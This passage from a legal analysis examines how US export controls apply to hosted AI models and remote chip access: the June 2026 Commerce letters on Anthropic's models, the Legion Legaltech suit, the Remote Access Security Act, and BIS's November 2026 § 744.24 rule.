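Commerce can also argue that access is dangerous because of what the model can do. A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a bank can use Mythos 5 to find the weakness and write the code without knowing how the model works, and a login serves that purpose as well as a copy of the weights. In a related argument, Loveless (2026), writing as an export attorney in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, says a fast and sweeping suspension is the conservative choice because the government can stop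 the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later.

This is a good reason for a government to want control over access, and it explains why officials might act before they have proof. It does not show that there was an export to stop.

The model's danger could matter legally because its answers might include working attack code, which the EAR may control. Rozenshtein argues that the case for banning all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters work. If they stop dangerous answers, a ban on everything else is hard to justify, but if they fail, Commerce can say it had to act in advance. The letter did not adopt this theory, but under it the disagreement over the Amazon jailbreak becomes a legal issue as well as a technical one.

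Commerce could have used a narrower rule, section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts some services by US persons even when they export nothing. Those services include support for military intelligence in the countries of concern. Because Anthropic is a US person, Commerce could have told it that it needed a license to serve military intelligence users in those countries, without claiming that a prompt and its answer are an export. That requirement would not have covered customers in Canada or employees in San Francisco, which may be why Commerce did not choose it.

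Treasury's sanctions power does extend to services. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control already bars some cloud-based services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to the Harvard Law Review essay. But the EAR is based on a separate law, and a ban on services under IEEPA does not change the EAR's definition of "release".

### Published models and free speech

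Fable 5 was on sale to the public for three days before the letter, so Anthropic could argue that the model was already published and therefore outside the EAR. Commerce would reply that Anthropic published a service and kept the model secret. That is true of the weights, which nobody outside Anthropic can download.

That reply is awkward for Commerce, however. If using Fable 5 does not disclose the model, there was no release to license. If it does, Anthropic had already disclosed the model to anyone who bought a subscription, which the EAR recognizes as a form of publication. Commerce could respond that Anthropic's terms of use restrict what customers may do with the model, so it was never available without limits. The publication argument does not apply to Mythos 5, which Anthropic never offered to the public.

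Critics also invoke the First Amendment, because an order that stops people from asking questions and reading the answers looks more like a restriction on speech than a ban on shipping a machine does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about an earlier version of the EAR, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A professor had written the code and wanted to post it online. A court reviewing the orders would have to decide whether text that a model writes for a customer has the same protection, and whether the government was targeting the words or what the system can do.

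IEEPA contains a more specific protection, the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using that act to control "informational materials". A customer has argued in a lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. Even if they do, neither of the two grounds Lutnick stated was IEEPA, and the Export Control Reform Act has no such clause. The argument would matter more if the government defended the letter under IEEPA or replaced it with a Treasury order.

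### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company, did so on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion has staff in Canada and says that losing Fable 5 there seriously harmed its business. It claims a "contractual right and license" to use the model, which it calls integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argues that the order exceeded the powers Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. It asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

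Legion faces an obstacle in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency. A company can still argue that an official acted with no legal authority or violated the Constitution, but courts rarely accept the first argument. Legion would have to persuade a judge that § 744.22(b) plainly cannot support a worldwide ban, or that access plainly is not an export. The second claim would be easier to make if Commerce had published a rule defining access as an export, because the judge would then have an official interpretation to test.

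Commerce also withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that a court has nothing left to stop. Courts do not always accept this argument when the defendant remains free to repeat what it did, and Lutnick expressly kept that option. Courts also sometimes hear disputes that would otherwise end too quickly to be reviewed, and this episode lasted only 18 days. Legion would still have to show a realistic prospect that Commerce would restrict the model again, and Anthropic's cooperation makes that less likely.

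As of early December 2026, no ruling in the case appears to be public, and no dismissal or settlement has been reported. No court appears to have decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

### After the withdrawal

The episode was hard to reconcile with the policy the White House had announced ten days earlier. President Trump's June 2 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The R Street Institute sees the Anthropic letter as imposing exactly the system the order had ruled out, with even less process.

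The institute also objects that Commerce singled out a company already in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. No similar letter to another developer is public, although Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. However, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners in late June at the government's request.

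In July, Kessler explicitly linked the voluntary arrangement to export control. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That statement gives developers a strong reason to cooperate even if they think a court would reject the legal theory, because their model would lose its lead long before they won a lawsuit. Kessler also expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models.

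The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have issued a rule on access to AI models since then. Its next major step, an interim rule of November 2026, covers chips and foreign data centers that rent out computing power. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could put the models it was concerned about in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. Other developers would then at least have known which abilities are likely to prompt a license requirement.

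The Anthropic letters applied only to Anthropic and did not amend the EAR. Other US providers with foreign customers are still subject to the same definitions of "export" and "release", and each now has to consider how BIS might read those definitions in a private letter.

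## Renting computing power from abroad: the Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule

A company in Shenzhen wants to train a language model and run it for customers across Asia. Its Singapore subsidiary rents servers containing Nvidia chips from a Malaysian firm, which keeps them in a data center in Johor. Engineers in Shenzhen log in over the internet, load their data, train the model and download the finished weights, while the chips stay in Malaysia.

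The subsidiary could not have bought those chips without a US license. Since November 2023, the EAR has required one for advanced AI chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, wherever the company itself operates. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied. Exporters had been unsure because the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing, had moved the requirement to another section of the regulations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent.

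The rules treated renting chips differently from exporting them, because BIS had said in its 2009 cloud opinion that computing capacity is a service outside the EAR. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, until November 2026, US export controls did not stop a data center from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips required a license.

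### Training for a Chinese customer: the May 2025 guidance

BIS first tried to narrow this gap with a policy statement on May 13, 2025. BIS (2025) called it an update to the earlier advisory opinions and described three activities that may need a license. An exporter may need one to send advanced chips to a cloud company if it knows the company will use them to train AI models for a customer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A cloud company that already has the chips may need one before it starts such training, because BIS treats a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer. A US person may need one to support the training, even if no chip changes hands.

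All three apply only if the exporter, cloud company or US person also knows that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Malaysian firm knows from its contract that its customer belongs to a Chinese group, and it can probably guess from the size of the order that the customer is training a model. It is much less likely to know who will use the model afterward. If the Shenzhen company is building a shopping assistant, the statement does not require a license.

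BIS warned that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid the license requirement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* advised treating any training for a Chinese customer as a red flag that calls for further checks. Companion guidance, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* summarizes, recommended extra review of data centers that can power more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. BIS also threatened to add foreign companies to its Entity List for training models that could support these uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Exports to listed companies require a license, so a Malaysian cloud company, for example, could lose its chip supply because of lawful work.

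The statement covers training but not inference, so it would not apply if the Shenzhen company downloaded an open model and rented thousands of chips to run it.

BIS has also used license conditions to restrict remote access. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China requires the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. These conditions bind only companies that receive chips under such a license, so they did not cover chips that had gone to Malaysia without one.

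### The Remote Access Security Act

Many members of Congress wanted to give BIS direct power over remote use. The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill that December. The House passed Lawler's bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins reported on March 20, 2026, that the legislation was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, and it does not appear to have become law since.

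The House bill would add a definition of "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act. The definition would cover a foreign person who uses an item under US export jurisdiction over a network from a different location. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

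The definition would cover some users inside the United States. An Indian engineer in Texas who uses a server in Virginia would fit it, because she is a foreign person in a different place from the server. The state of mind in the definition applies to the foreign person's access rather than the provider's conduct. BIS would still have to decide in its regulations how much a provider must know before it becomes liable.

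The bill would add remote access to the section of the statute that lists what the President may control, and to the section on licensing. It would not restrict anything until BIS wrote rules naming the items, the users and the standard for reviewing applications. Latham & Watkins notes that these rules could cover many items besides chips, or only certain items or customers.

The House version of the Remote Access Security Act could easily cover hosted models. The weights of a closed model on a server in Virginia are subject to the EAR even if they are only EAR99, so a customer in Jakarta who sends the model a prompt is arguably using an item under US jurisdiction over a network. Commerce would no longer need to explain how an answer "releases" a model, which was the weak point of its June 2026 letters to Anthropic. The Senate version is more specific, mentioning access for training models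 that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations or certain kinds of surveillance. Asking a finished model questions is not obviously training, so that version would help Commerce less in a case like Anthropic's.

### A gap or a clarification

The bill's sponsors and supporters have described current law in two ways. McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models by remotely using chips under US jurisdiction, which implies that the bill would create that authority. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing just as it covers physical chips, which could mean that the bill only confirms an authority BIS already has.

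The text of the bill supports McCormick somewhat better. The statute already lets the government control exports, reexports, transfers within a foreign country and certain activities of US persons. That list covers some services by an American cloud company, but it does not obviously cover a Malaysian firm that rents out its servers. The bill would add access by a foreign person to the list, regardless of who provides it, and amend the licensing section to match. Congress would not need these changes if "export" already included a remote login.

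The bill is not conclusive evidence of what the law meant before it, because Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already has. BIS's own conduct is better evidence, since the agency told companies in 2009 and 2014 that remote use was not an export and left those opinions in place.

Moolenaar's later statement also fits McCormick's reading because it refers to "loopholes", a word people usually use for something legal. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed BIS's November rule as a step toward closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years".

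### The license in § 744.24

BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centers in third countries. The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, where older rules use "AI", because an executive order changed the term.

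The new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the person doing so knows that a data center will use them to give certain customers "direct or indirect access" to a "significant volume" of computing power. These customers are companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case.

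The restrictions now apply even if the exporter knows of no link to weapons or military intelligence. The customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power are enough to trigger them, so they cover the Shenzhen company's shopping assistant just as they would a missile simulator.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of chip speed. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia rates the H100, introduced in 2022, at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. It therefore takes 759 H100s to exceed the threshold. Nvidia's later B200 is more than twice as fast by this measure, and about 334 of them would exceed it.

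An installation of 759 H100s is small by current standards. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the chips need about one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the level at which BIS's 2025 guidance recommended extra review. They are also too few to train a leading model quickly. At 40 percent of their rated speed, which is fairly typical for large training runs, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. They could, however, fine-tune large open models and run them for many users. BIS said it was concerned with "training or running" advanced models, which closes the gap that the 2025 statement left for inference.

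TPP measures speed, not total computation, so a customer that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds 12,000,000, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it despite getting over 300 times as much computation. BIS's explanation refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" elsewhere, so it is not entirely clear whether ten unrelated Chinese customers with 80 H100s each count together. A cautious operator would add them up.

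### Linked data centers and changes of use

A provider cannot stay under the threshold by splitting an order between buildings that work together. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" as one. These facilities are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Malaysian firm gave the Shenzhen company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 more in a linked center in Jakarta, the total TPP would be about 12.7 million, and the license requirement would apply.

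Cloud companies commonly link their data centers so they can move work to wherever chips are free. If the rule adds customers together, a large provider could therefore exceed the threshold by serving many small Chinese customers in several countries. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating computing power for customers headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau from the rest, and that they raise the counting method in their comments to BIS.

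The license requirement can also arise long after the chips arrive. Suppose the Malaysian firm bought 2,000 H100s for a local bank, the bank left, and the firm then offered them to the Shenzhen company. The chips stay in the same racks, but the change in use counts as a transfer within Malaysia and needs a license. The requirement applies to whichever company has the chips at the time, even if it had no part in the original export.

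Building the chips into a foreign product does not help either, because companies cannot rely on the EAR's de minimis rule for § 744.24.

BIS now also requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might be diverted. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The Malaysian firm therefore needs a license for new chips whoever its customers are. An American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia does not, but it would still need one under § 744.24 if it planned to rent more than the threshold amount to the Shenzhen company.

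### Existing customers and recommender systems

Some data centers were already providing this much computing power to Chinese-owned customers when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date. The rule uses the word "obtain", not "apply for", so an operator depends on BIS to decide in time.

According to BIS, an operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". Breaching a license requirement would normally lead to a fine or prosecution, so this penalty suggests that BIS may not regard the continued service itself as a violation, at least where the chips arrived lawfully and their use has not changed. BIS can still punish the operator effectively by cutting off its supply of new chips.

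The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. BIS said these systems do not pose the same national security threat. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent several thousand H100s in Johor to recommend shoes to its customers, and the data center would not need a license under § 744.24.

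The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, which an ordinary cloud provider may not be able to see. A customer can use the same H100s to rank products during the day and train a language model at night. In 2009 BIS found it reassuring that a provider did not know what its customers were running, but a provider that relies on this exception has to find out. Companies also increasingly build recommender systems around language models, so it may be hard to distinguish training a recommender from training a general-purpose model.

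### Why the rule need not call a login an export

Under Section 744.24, the export is the shipment of chips to Malaysia, or the transfer when their use changes. The section does not treat the Shenzhen engineers' logins as exports, but the remote customer matters because serving it is the purpose of the shipment. BIS has long restricted ordinary goods based on what the buyer will do with them. An exporter who can normally ship a pump abroad without a license may need one if it knows the pump is going to a chemical weapons plant. That requirement does not depend on treating the chemicals as an export.

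The November 2026 rule has a much firmer legal basis than the June letters to Anthropic, which had to treat a customer's use of a model as an export of it. Wiley's alert concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's older position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

The rule is more limited when the chips are in the United States. If the Shenzhen company rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, nobody exports the chips, and a change of customer is not a transfer under the EAR because that term covers only changes within a foreign country. On that reading, § 744.24 requires no license, although the customer, the chips and the work are the same as in Johor. BIS's long-standing controls on US persons who support military intelligence or weapons programs would still apply to the American provider, but only if it had the necessary knowledge. The House bill would cover the Virginia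 case directly, which is a good reason for its supporters to keep pressing for it.

BIS could adapt the method to models that run abroad. A US developer that copies its weights to a data center in Mumbai exports a file, and BIS could require a license if the developer knows that a Chinese company will use the model there. BIS could do this even though weights have no control list entry, because end-use controls can apply to EAR99 items. The method would not work when the weights stay in the United States and foreign customers send in their prompts, which is the more common arrangement.

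### Selling answers instead of chips

Suppose the Malaysian firm instead loads an open model onto its own H100s and sells access through an API, so the Shenzhen company buys the model's answers rather than renting servers. Whether § 744.24 still applies depends on whether the customer has "indirect access" to computing power.

The rule can be read that way. A model uses computing power to produce every answer, and "indirect" has to cover something that "direct" does not. The rule also covers computing power provided "for" a Chinese-owned company, which fits a provider that runs a model on the company's behalf. BIS wanted to control running advanced models as well as training them, and under a narrower reading a provider could avoid the rule by installing the customer's chosen model itself and calling the service an API.

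There is also a good case that "indirect" does not cover customers who only query a hosted model. A customer who rents a server can use it to train a model or simulate a warhead, while a customer who buys answers gets only text from a model someone else chose and cannot train anything on those chips. In a chip rule, "indirect" is more naturally read as a way to catch resellers and shell companies that rent servers and pass on the login. BIS also said in the Diffusion Rule that it was not restricting access to models through APIs. If it had meant to reverse that position, it would probably have mentioned hosted models in its summary of the new rule, and it did not.

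The second reading seems to fit an ordinary API that many customers share, while the first seems to fit a service built around one Chinese customer. If the provider sets aside 1,000 H100s for the Shenzhen company and runs the company's own fine-tuned model on them, BIS could easily call that indirect access, because the company gets nearly everything it would get from renting the servers.

For a shared API, the threshold may make it unnecessary to interpret "indirect" in most cases. Suppose each H100 generates 1,000 tokens a second across all the customers it serves at once. The 759 chips at the threshold would then generate about 66 billion tokens a day. A law office in Shanghai that summarizes contracts would not come near that, but a Chinese company that put the model into a popular phone app might.

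The threshold also makes § 744.24 poorly suited to preventing distillation. A laboratory that collected five billion tokens of a stronger model's answers over a month would use about 0.25 percent of the threshold capacity. The June letters, whatever their legal faults, did apply to such a laboratory.

The position of a Chinese model developer is clearer. If the Shenzhen company runs its own model on 1,000 rented H100s and sells answers to customers in Indonesia, it receives the computing power, so the data center needs a license even though no end user is Chinese. If the Malaysian firm instead downloads the same model and sells answers to the same customers on its own account, the Shenzhen company receives no computing power and the rule does not appear to apply, though the customers might not notice any difference.

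### Deployments before the rule

BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that gave remote access to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. These assertions matter to the Malaysian firm because it may have rented out its chips for years on the understanding that the service was unregulated.

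BIS could treat an earlier deployment as unlawful on either of two grounds in its existing rules. The 2025 statement applies if the provider or exporter knew of a military intelligence or weapons use. The 2023 requirement covers chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If the Malaysian firm bought 5,000 chips to fill a single order from the Shenzhen company, and designed the building for that company, BIS could argue that the chips were always for the Shenzhen company, despite the lease. The argument is much weaker if a data center bought chips for general use and later took on a Chinese customer as one of many.

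Operators can reply that BIS had told cloud companies since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The 2025 statement restricted only training for a particular end use, and BIS has now written a new rule to cover the rest. The agency calls the new rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, which ordinarily means that it covers something the earlier rules did not.

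If servers were shipped unlawfully, an operator could commit a new violation by keeping them running. The EAR's General Prohibition Ten forbids people to use, store or service an item when they know a violation has occurred in connection with it. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said that "bona fide" data center operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of that guidance, "until further notice". Baker McKenzie (2026) interprets this as a limited exception to General Prohibition Ten and notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The firm advises operators to recheck their obligations whenever they accept new customers, add capacity or change their services.

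An operator that applies for a license under the 90-day provision will presumably have to describe the service it has been providing. If it thinks BIS might treat that service as a past violation, it needs to decide before February whether to make a voluntary disclosure as well.
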